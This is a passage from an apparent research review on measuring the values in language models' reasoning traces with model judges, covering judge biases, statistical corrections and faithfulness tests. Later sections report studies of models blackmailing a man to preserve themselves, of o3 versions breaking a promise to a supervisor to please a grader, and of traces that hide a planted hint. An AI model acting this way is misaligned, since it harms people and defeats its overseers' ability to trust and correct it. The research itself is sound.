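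A convincing conclusion may mislead a judge too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also lists a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning steps and check only whether the final result is correct. Researchers can guard against this by hiding the final answer from the judge when it codes a trace, as Samway and colleagues did.

### Leniency and the judge's own values

Judges differ in how much evidence they need before applying a label or giving a high score. In the story experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections an average of 3.50 out of 7, while Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.02. Switching the judge from Claude to Mistral would make every model look much better.

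Model judges can also be too lenient in applying particular labels. In value coding, the models tested by Chetvergov and colleagues often labelled universalism as benevolence but seldom the reverse. Such errors inflate the count of one value at the expense of another, and coding more texts does not remove the bias. If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the totals statistically.

A judge's own values might also affect its labels. It could pick out the considerations that its training emphasised, or code a position that conflicts with its values as lacking any moral basis. *BiasScope* lists a "moral bias" of this kind, in which a judge's ethical standards lead it to dismiss accurate information. Epstein and colleagues found a link between people's own values and the values they saw in posts, but no comparable result seems to exist for models that code values. Such a result would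 be difficult to obtain because models' answers to value questionnaires vary so little.

### Tests that expose these errors

Researchers can test for most of these errors by changing something that shouldn't affect the labels.

| Possible error | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Family preference | Have judges from several developers code every model's traces | A judge finds more of a value in related models' traces than other judges do, beyond its general leniency |
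| Label order | Shuffle the list of values | Labels change more often than when the same prompt runs twice |
| Length | Add passages that express no value | New value labels appear |
| Moral vocabulary | Paraphrase the trace in plain words, keeping its reasons | Labels disappear |
| Leniency | Compare the judge's totals with human coders' totals for each value | The judge finds the value consistently more or less often |
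| The judge's own values | Write paired traces in which opposite values win | The judge recognises one value's victory more often than the other's |

To illustrate family preference, suppose judge A belongs to the same family as model A, and judge B to the same family as model B. Judge A finds honesty in 50 per cent of model A's traces and 34 per cent of model B's, while judge B finds it in 40 and 32 per cent. Judge A's rate is therefore ten points higher than judge B's for model A, but only two points higher for model B. The eight-point difference between those gaps is the two judges' family effects combined. Deciding which judge is right requires reliable reference labels, because judge A might simply interpret model A's prose more accurately.

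Hiding the author's name is easy to do and removes the kind of labelling effect that Chae and colleagues measured. Researchers should also delete places where a model names itself or its developer. But a judge may still recognise the author's habits. A simple program that used only the choice of story elements correctly identified which of the ten models had made the choice in 50.7 per cent of cases, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

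Paraphrasing hides more of the author's style, but it can alter the reasons or introduce a new style that is familiar to one of the judges. People should check a sample of the paraphrases, and the model that writes them should come from a different family than the judges. Errors in the text can also distort the measurement. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) examines this problem for judges that decide which option a narrative supports.

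### What panels of judges cannot fix

Using several judges reduces errors that only one of them makes. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, although some remained. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports that having another model from the judge's family check its verdicts recovers only part of the accuracy lost to bias. A checker from another family can recover more, but which checker works best depends on the bias.

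Taking a majority vote among model judges doesn't correct an error that most of them share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, barely better than its best member at 71.8 per cent. All nine judges chose the same label for 319 pairs, and 9.1 per cent of those labels were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

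When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were contradictions reported where there were none, although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5 per cent of pairs. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Researchers can express this overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

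Here, n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

The errors of more accurate judges may be even more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different developers, were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

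Treating every judge's vote as separate evidence can therefore produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether one set of responses was significantly better. In up to 28 per cent of samples, the difference was significant only if they counted the ten votes on each pair as independent. A study of values should base its confidence intervals on the number of traces, not the number of votes.

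These experiments used sentence pairs and preferences. The closest evidence on values comes from *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 sorted short value terms into moral foundations. It matched a jury of three models on 89.7 per cent of the 8,088 terms where the jury was unanimous and 60.6 per cent of the 5,217 where it was split. The paper treats the labels for clear-cut terms as reliable, but it had no human labels to check them against, so the models could have agreed partly because they made the same mistakes.

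A panel also can't decide what a label should mean. If the codebook doesn't distinguish mentioning honesty from relying on it, nine judges may all apply a reading the researcher didn't intend. Human coders should therefore check some of the traces on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they disagree. If 3 per cent of the unanimous labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error.

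## Estimating how often a value occurs from imperfect labels

A study that reports how often a model expresses honesty usually gives the share of traces in which a judge found it. That share includes false detections and leaves out the traces the judge missed. If researchers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true rate from the reported share.

They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of traces with the value that the judge labels as having it. Specificity is the share of traces without the value that the judge labels as lacking it. The judge's positive labels come from both groups of traces, so:

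observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 labels 30 per cent of traces as expressing honesty. The estimated true rate is 0.20 / 0.75, or 26.7 per cent. In 1,000 traces, the judge would correctly label 227 of the 267 that express honesty and wrongly label 73 of the other 733.

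This judge overestimates how often a value occurs when the true rate is below 40 per cent of traces and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. The estimated rates of common and rare values are therefore closer together than the true rates.

The bottom of the fraction, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers, and researchers can only estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited set of human-coded traces. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

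variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and n is the number of traces the judge coded. The numbers of human-coded traces without and with the value are m₀ and m₁. With 100,000 judge-coded traces and 100 human-coded traces of each kind, the 95 per cent interval for honesty runs from about 20 to 33 per cent. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes would run from 29.7 to 30.3 per cent and exclude the true rate.

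### Rare values

Suppose 1 per cent of traces express a value, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98. Out of 10,000 traces, it detects the value in 85 of the 100 that express it, but also in 198 of the 9,900 that don't. It labels 98 per cent of all traces correctly, slightly fewer than the 99 per cent a judge would get by never detecting the value, and only 30 per cent of its detections are correct.

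The observed rate is 2.83 per cent, nearly three times the true rate of 1 per cent. The formula recovers the true rate only if the specificity is exactly right. If researchers estimate it at 0.985, the corrected rate is 1.6 per cent; at 0.975 it is 0.4 per cent, and at 0.97 it is negative. To estimate the specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to code about 3,000 traces that lack the value. For most rare values, researchers would do better to have people check every detection and report how many are correct, while acknowledging that the judge missed others.

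### False differences between models

If a judge is equally accurate on two models' traces, its mistakes shrink the difference between them but cannot create one. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by J, so with a J of 0.75, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5 points.

Unequal accuracy is more dangerous. It can arise when a judge reads one model's prose more easily. Suppose two models each express honesty in 25 per cent of their traces. The judge's specificity is 0.90 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for model A and 0.70 for model B. The observed rates are then 30 and 25 per cent. With 10,000 traces from each model, that gap would be about eight times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant on any test even though the true rates are equal.

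Correcting both rates with the judge's average sensitivity of 0.80 gives estimates of 28.6 and 21.4 per cent, which widens the false gap from five points to seven. Correcting each rate with the judge's sensitivity for that model gives 25 per cent for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. The judges graded models' answers to exam questions rather than coding values, but the true difference in accuracy was known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

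Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. On mathematics questions, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the two models were nearly tied and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them. A researcher who compares models therefore needs human-coded traces from each one, even when there is no clear difference in J.

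### Weakened correlations

Many studies also ask whether a value goes together with something else, such as how a model acts. Random mistakes in the labels make such relationships look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here is the share of variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than noise. If honesty scores have a reliability of 0.60 and a measure of conduct has a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 between honesty and conduct will appear as about 0.35. A weak correlation between stated values and conduct may therefore come partly from poor coding.

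Labelling errors distort results most for rare values. The judge that was right about 98 per cent of traces produces labels that correlate at only 0.50 with the truth, which would halve any correlation between the value and another variable.

The formula assumes that the mistakes in the two measures are unrelated. If one judge codes both the trace and the conduct, an honest-sounding trace might lead it to score the conduct as more honest, which could make the observed correlation too high.

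### Combining judge labels with a human-coded sample

Researchers can also estimate the judge's overall error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average over all the texts and subtract its average error on a random sample that people have coded:

estimate = judge's rate in all traces − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

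Suppose a judge finds honesty in 30 per cent of 100,000 traces. In a random sample of 200, the judge finds it in 62 and people find it in 55. The judge's rate in the sample is 3.5 points too high, so the estimate is 26.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / human-coded traces + variance of the judge's labels / judge-coded traces)

The second term almost disappears when the judge codes very many traces. The interval's width then depends on how much the judge's errors vary, and an accurate judge gives a narrower interval than the human labels would alone. The interval is valid however the judge is biased, as long as the human labels are correct, the human-labeled sample is drawn at random from the traces being studied, and nobody has used that sample to tune the judge's prompt.

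A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a poor judge, the weight falls towards zero, so the estimate is close to the average of the human labels. The table shows what each method would typically give in the honesty example, with 200 randomly chosen human-coded traces and 100,000 judge-coded ones.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
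|---|---|---|
| Judge labels alone | 30.0% | ±0.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 26.7% | ±6.1 points |
| Error-correction formula | 26.7% | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 26.7% | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ | 26.7% | ±4.2 points |

The 100,000 judge labels add almost nothing when researchers use the error-correction formula. With prediction-powered inference, they improve the estimate as much as about 150 extra human labels would, and with PPI++ as much as about 220. These methods do better because they use the human-coded traces to estimate both how common honesty is and how the judge errs.

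Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction formula can beat human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. They tested seven judges on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The formula does have an advantage when the human-coded traces come from a different set of prompts. The honesty judge's rate is 3.3 points too high when the true rate is 26.7 per cent, but five points too low when it is 60 per cent, so an average error measured on one set of prompts can't correct the results for another set where the value is more common. The formula still works there if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption may not hold if the new prompts produce longer traces or subtler appeals to honesty, so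 a fresh random sample is safer.

PPI++ was the best method in Fiedler's comparison, but it could still be inaccurate when the judge was very poor. On the biology questions, its estimate correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8. The interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, did not include the true value.

### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know what a value depends on, for instance whether models appeal to honesty more in medical dilemmas than in business ones. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show how misleading raw labels can be for such questions. In one simulation the labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet the 95 per cent intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. Their solution, design-based supervised learning, replaces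 each label with a corrected one:

corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

The prediction comes from a statistical model that estimates the human label from the judge's label and other facts about the text. To avoid overfitting, the researchers train the model on human-coded texts from outside the group it is predicting. R is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the researchers would choose the text for human coding. If nobody coded a text, its prediction stays the same.

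Suppose people code a random tenth of the traces. For one of them, the prediction is 0.8, but the human coder finds no honesty and codes it 0. Its corrected label is 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. This number doesn't make sense for a single trace, but the trace also represents nine others that nobody checked, and the corrected labels are right on average. Researchers then use them as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

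The method makes no assumptions about the judge's mistakes. It requires correct human labels, and every text must have a known, non-zero chance of being coded by a human. That chance can vary, so researchers could code half of the traces in which the judge found a rare value and 2 per cent of the rest. They must then weight each coded trace by the inverse of its probability, because oversampling the judge's detections makes its sensitivity look too high. Missed traces remain a problem, because in the example of the 1 per cent value, the 2 per cent sample would usually contain none of the 15 traces the judge missed. If it contained one, that trace would count as 50 and raise the estimated rate by about half a percentage point.

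Egami and colleagues tested the method on social-science texts rather than models' reasoning. For misinformation, the rate estimated from the judge's labels alone was off by nine points, and its intervals almost never contained the true rate. After correction with 100 human labels, the intervals contained the true rate 96 per cent of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the judge was only 57 per cent accurate, adding its labels to the human ones reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.9.

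### When human coders disagree

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the human coders count every mention of honesty as an expression of it, the corrected estimate will be the rate of mentions, and its interval will still look valid. Lee and colleagues assume that coders agree or have a set procedure for resolving their differences.

A majority vote keeps any bias the coders share, so Chew and Williams (2026) propose in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* that two people code a random sample and an expert decides the correct label for part of it. They use the expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then use the corrected human labels to correct the judge's. The expert can focus on texts the coders disagreed on but must also review some they agreed on.

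In simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the ordinary coders' labels contained useful information. The result is still an estimate of how often the expert's procedure would assign the label. Statistical correction can't establish whether that procedure measures honesty, which is a question of construct validity.

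Researchers who keep every coder's label for ambiguous traces can instead use prediction-powered inference to estimate the average share of coders who would find honesty in a trace.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, remove the need for correct human labels by combining at least three imperfect coders, which can all be models. Their method assumes that the coders' mistakes are unrelated after accounting for the true label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. Judges can therefore share a weakness on long traces if researchers include length as a feature. But nine judges in Kohli's experiment provided only about as much information as two independent ones, and measured features of the text would not capture a shared misunderstanding of honesty. Researchers can test the assumption statistically if they have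 more than three coders, but human labels are still the safer basis for coding values.

### How the choice of judge changes conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science, mostly on human-written texts such as tweets, news articles and party manifestos. Eighteen models assigned 13 million labels, using at least five prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, and compared each result with the one from human labels.

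The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, and the smallest about half the time. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32 per cent of the differences found with the human labels and reversed the direction of 4 per cent. High agreement between human coders didn't predict fewer errors.

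For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, a researcher could find at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a statistically significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70 per cent. In a study of values, a researcher could similarly try several judges until one rated one model as more honest than another, then report only that judge.

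These figures depend on a strict definition of error. If a difference is just significant with human labels and just misses significance with a model's labels, it counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold but remained substantial far from it. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers discarded texts on which human coders disagreed, and such texts are common in value coding, so error rates there may be higher.

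Human labels alone gave the best protection against false findings. With only 100 of them, about 10 per cent of comparisons with no real difference appeared significant, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false findings, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. Much of this happens because their intervals reflect the real uncertainty, and a small human sample often can't establish a small difference. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that used a model. In tests by Egami and colleagues, however, corrected estimates slightly outperformed human labels alone, so researchers should compare the intervals from both approaches on their own data before assuming that the model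 judge helps.

To prevent selective reporting, Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing models and prompts in advance and publishing the results from every combination tested. Fiedler adds that a report should say whether its rates are corrected, how many human labels the correction used and whether they covered each model. It should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and the difference in J between any models it compares. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

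## Whether stated values explain or predict what a model does

Even an accurate count of how often a model writes about honesty may reveal little about how honestly it acts. A trace can omit what drove the answer. In Young's planted-hint experiment, even by the most generous count, the model did not acknowledge the hint in 17 per cent of the traces where it had followed it. A trace can also justify a choice the model has effectively already made, or repeat phrases that training has rewarded.

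*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a reasoning trace that contains enough information to reach the answer from one that the answer depends on. A trace that justifies a choice already made can contain every relevant reason even though the model answered directly from the prompt. Coders see only the text, so they can check whether the reasons are there but not whether the answer depended on them.

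Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning mode off (or at its minimum) and then on. The models gave each of their answers one of six labels, such as utilitarian or deontological. Turning reasoning on changed a model's usual label in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, but its usual verdict in only 1 to 9 per cent. This could mean that reasoning changes explanations more readily than decisions. But the models had six labels to choose from and only two verdicts, and their labels also varied more between runs with identical settings. Labels varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 0 to 7 for verdicts.

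### Removing a stated value

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers who use reasoning traces as evidence should test whether the traces represent the model's decision process, and report the result. The most direct test is to remove a value from the trace and see whether the answer changes. The researcher cuts the trace just before the sentence that states the value, has the model continue many times, and keeps only the continuations that don't bring the value back. The researcher then has the model continue many times with the sentence included, and compares the answers. If the model reports a colleague's error in 80 of 100 continuations with a sentence about honesty and 79 of 100 without it, the sentence made little difference.

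Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied this test to a scenario in which models sometimes threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to preserve themselves. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. A removed idea often reappeared later in the trace, so they kept removing it until it stayed out. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually stayed out after one to four attempts, sooner than any other kind. Removing them barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. From a hypothetical baseline of 50%, the measured effect would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

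Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations, and that this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. Their evidence supports the claim about the sentences better than the claim about the motive, because deleting a sentence leaves the threat to the model in the prompt, and the model may respond to that threat without writing about it. To test the motive, researchers would have to remove the threat from the prompt.

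An unnaturally worded edit can also make an influential value look irrelevant. When the researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, handwritten sentences and ones taken from other traces had little effect on average. Sentences that the same model generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

*MoReBench* reports a test in which researchers replaced three models' entire reasoning traces on 30 dilemmas with reasoning written by experts. The models changed their original choice in 1.3 to 9.6 per cent of cases when the new reasoning supported that choice, and in 80.7 to 92.3 per cent when it supported the opposite one. The paper concludes that models' reasoning about its dilemmas is probably faithful.

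The results show that models use what is in the trace, but the models may have followed only the experts' conclusions. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that in factual question answering, most of a trace's value comes from its final conclusion. Researchers could test whether this also holds for moral dilemmas by deleting the experts' conclusions and keeping only their reasons.

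Some influences on a model's reasoning can't be removed by deleting a single sentence. Macar and colleagues collected traces in which a hint had pushed a model towards a wrong answer but was never mentioned. They copied longer and longer portions of each trace into a prompt that didn't contain the hint. As the portions grew, the model gave the hinted answer more often, usually without a sudden jump, which suggests that the hint had slightly biased many steps. A value that the model never states could bias its reasoning in the same way.

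### Can readers tell which steps matter?

A coder who records that a model relied on a value is judging what affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can make such judgements, mainly using mathematical problems. They defined a step's importance as the change it made to the probability of the model's final answer, estimated by having the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace. In one trace, two sentences about looking for a possible error seemed almost interchangeable, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

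The researchers called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential in the traces used for the main test. The readers were model judges, and without special training even the best scored about a ninth of what was possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped, but mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in those traces, and 8 to 16 per cent in traces that ended in a right answer.

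It is unclear how far this applies to values. The traces came from small models, and moral dilemmas seldom contain anything as definite as an arithmetic error. A step can also score zero because it was predictable. If a model always considers consent in medical dilemmas, it will raise consent again whenever it continues from an earlier point. The sentence about consent will then seem to have no effect, even if consent determines every answer. Macar and colleagues' method avoids this problem by keeping the idea out of the continuations.

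Du and colleagues also ran a small test on moral judgements, using 100 anecdotes in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning trace contained at least one consequential step in 58 per cent of cases. That fell to 15 per cent when the prompt hinted that the author was not in the wrong, and the model agreed with the hint 95 per cent of the time. In most of the hinted cases, the verdict was probably almost settled before the reasoning began. Even if coders labelled the values in those traces with perfect reliability, they could be labelling justifications for a verdict the model had already largely reached.

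### Changing the stakes

Researchers can also change the prompt rather than the trace. Suppose a model refuses to sell a pensioner an expensive add-on and writes that the price would cause hardship. If that is the reason, the model should refuse more often as the price rises.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which the price rises in five steps, from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension, and each version has five paraphrases. The paraphrases show how much a model's choices vary when nothing morally relevant has changed. A change in price has to shift the choices by more than the paraphrases do to count as evidence that the model responds to hardship.

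Researchers can vary several considerations at once. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) had 20 models judge whether to launch a war under all 32 combinations of five factors, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. If a model's traces mostly discuss civilian victims but its decisions change mainly with economic cost, the traces give a misleading picture of its priorities.

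How the factors compare depends on how far apart "low" and "high" are for each one. The five factors will also appear to have no effect on a model that rejects every war, although it may give great weight to civilian welfare.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) varies how large the downside of honesty is and records whether models recommend deception. The paper acknowledges that a model's recommendation may differ from what it would do under pressure.

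### What models say they value and what they choose

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which observers infer from people's choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with the decisions they make in concrete scenarios.

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated values with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas, using 16 values based on principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. In one dilemma, an AI system can report that another system has exaggerated a drug's performance, or stay silent so that dying children keep receiving the drug. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values behind each option, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen option.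 To measure stated values, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, in 1,200 questions.

The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the results show that stated values were a poor guide to choices, but not that the models tended to act against them.

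A revealed value isn't necessarily a motive either. A model might report the exaggerated results to protect future patients, but its choice would still count as favoring truthfulness.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on the same values and dilemmas and found that the correlation depends heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give.

| Answers allowed about values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between rankings |
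|---|---|---|
| One value or the other | One action or the other | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | One action or the other | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | Also "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

Letting models decline to choose between values removed weak preferences from the stated ranking, so the remaining preferences better matched the models' choices in dilemmas. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, which left too few decisions for a dependable ranking. A single correlation therefore can't show how closely a model's choices match its stated values. Adding a model's stated ranking to its instructions didn't reliably improve the match, and made it worse for Claude models.

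*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested whether models changed their decisions in everyday dilemmas when researchers repeated the dilemmas and named the values behind each action. Larger models and those trained to follow human preferences were generally more likely to keep their original decisions.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* comes closer to coding reasoning traces, because a judge applied the same value labels to models' reasoning and to the advice that followed. The table gives F1 scores for how closely each model's advice matched its stated values across 500 scenarios. Random labels would score about 0.30.

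| Model | Advice given directly | Advice given after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Three of the four models followed their stated values slightly less closely after reasoning. The prompt imposed the four reasoning steps, so models trained to reason might behave differently. The judge agreed only moderately with human coders (a kappa of about 0.62), which probably lowered all the scores.

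GPT-4o often brought up stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while security and universalism were more likely to appear in both. The paper calls the omission of a value from the advice "suppression". But a good adviser also considers things that turn out not to matter, so a value missing from the advice isn't necessarily one the model failed to act on.

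### Predicting choices in new cases

If coded values describe a lasting disposition, they should predict choices that researchers didn't use to measure them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who signs as Tim tested this with 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. The questions came from the stress test of developers' specifications, and the labels described models' answers rather than their reasoning. Tim used 90 per cent of the questions to rank 3,302 values for each model, then predicted which value would win in the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4 per cent for o4-mini to 88.1 per cent for Grok-4.

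Random guessing would be right half the time, but that may be too low a baseline. Some questions nudged the model towards one of the two values, and Tim's statistical model included a term for this effect. If the predictions used that term, part of their accuracy came from the wording of the questions rather than the models' values.

The rankings also predicted behaviour better than chance in longer conversations with an automated auditor, although Tim chose value pairs for which the rankings implied strong preferences. They did little to predict refusals. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to the values a model ranked highest mostly didn't make it more likely to comply, perhaps because training had given it firmer rules about what to refuse. A ranking that predicts how a model writes a story may therefore fail to predict its behaviour in the cases that matter most for safety.

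Chiu and colleagues tested whether revealed values predict behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models assist with harmful requests. Across 28 models, those that gave more weight to privacy and truthfulness in the dilemmas tended to be safer (correlations of 0.51 and 0.43), while those that gave more weight to care tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 correlations were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. But many of the models belonged to the same families, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 28 unrelated models.

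A comparable test for reasoning traces would measure how often each model appeals to honesty in one set of dilemmas, then check whether the models that appeal to it most also act most honestly in another set. A program should be able to verify the conduct, for example by checking whether a report matches the data, so that the same judge doesn't score both the reasoning and the conduct.

### Changing what a model believes

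Researchers can predict a model's behavior accurately without knowing its motive. A model that values honesty and one that pursues a high score will both keep their promises as long as honesty earns a high score. Researchers can distinguish these motives by changing what the model expects to be rewarded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during training, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor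 not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The documents described the grader and the company's leadership as disagreeing. Otherwise, a model might have assumed that everyone shared the grader's preference and followed it to be helpful.

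Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader in three of four tests. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model.

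The late version's traces often included its reason for breaking the promise, but coding traces would not have been enough to explain everything the o3 versions did. In other tests, they wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

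### Hidden traces, trained language and recognised tests

Developers of closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning, so a coder may be labelling another model's account of it. In *MoReBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning scored 36.1 out of 100 and its final answers scored 74.3. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model whose full reasoning was available, scored 69.8 for its reasoning and 77.6 for its final answers. Gemini's summaries may have left out considerations that the full reasoning contained.

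Researchers who have only a summary of a trace also can't run the most informative tests, which involve deleting a sentence from the trace or making the model continue from that point. Macar and colleagues used models with downloadable weights, while Højmark and colleagues could work with o3 because their study was a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI.

Models can produce very different amounts of reasoning even at comparable settings. At the light settings Madur used, the average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so a count of values would mainly reflect how long the reasoning was.

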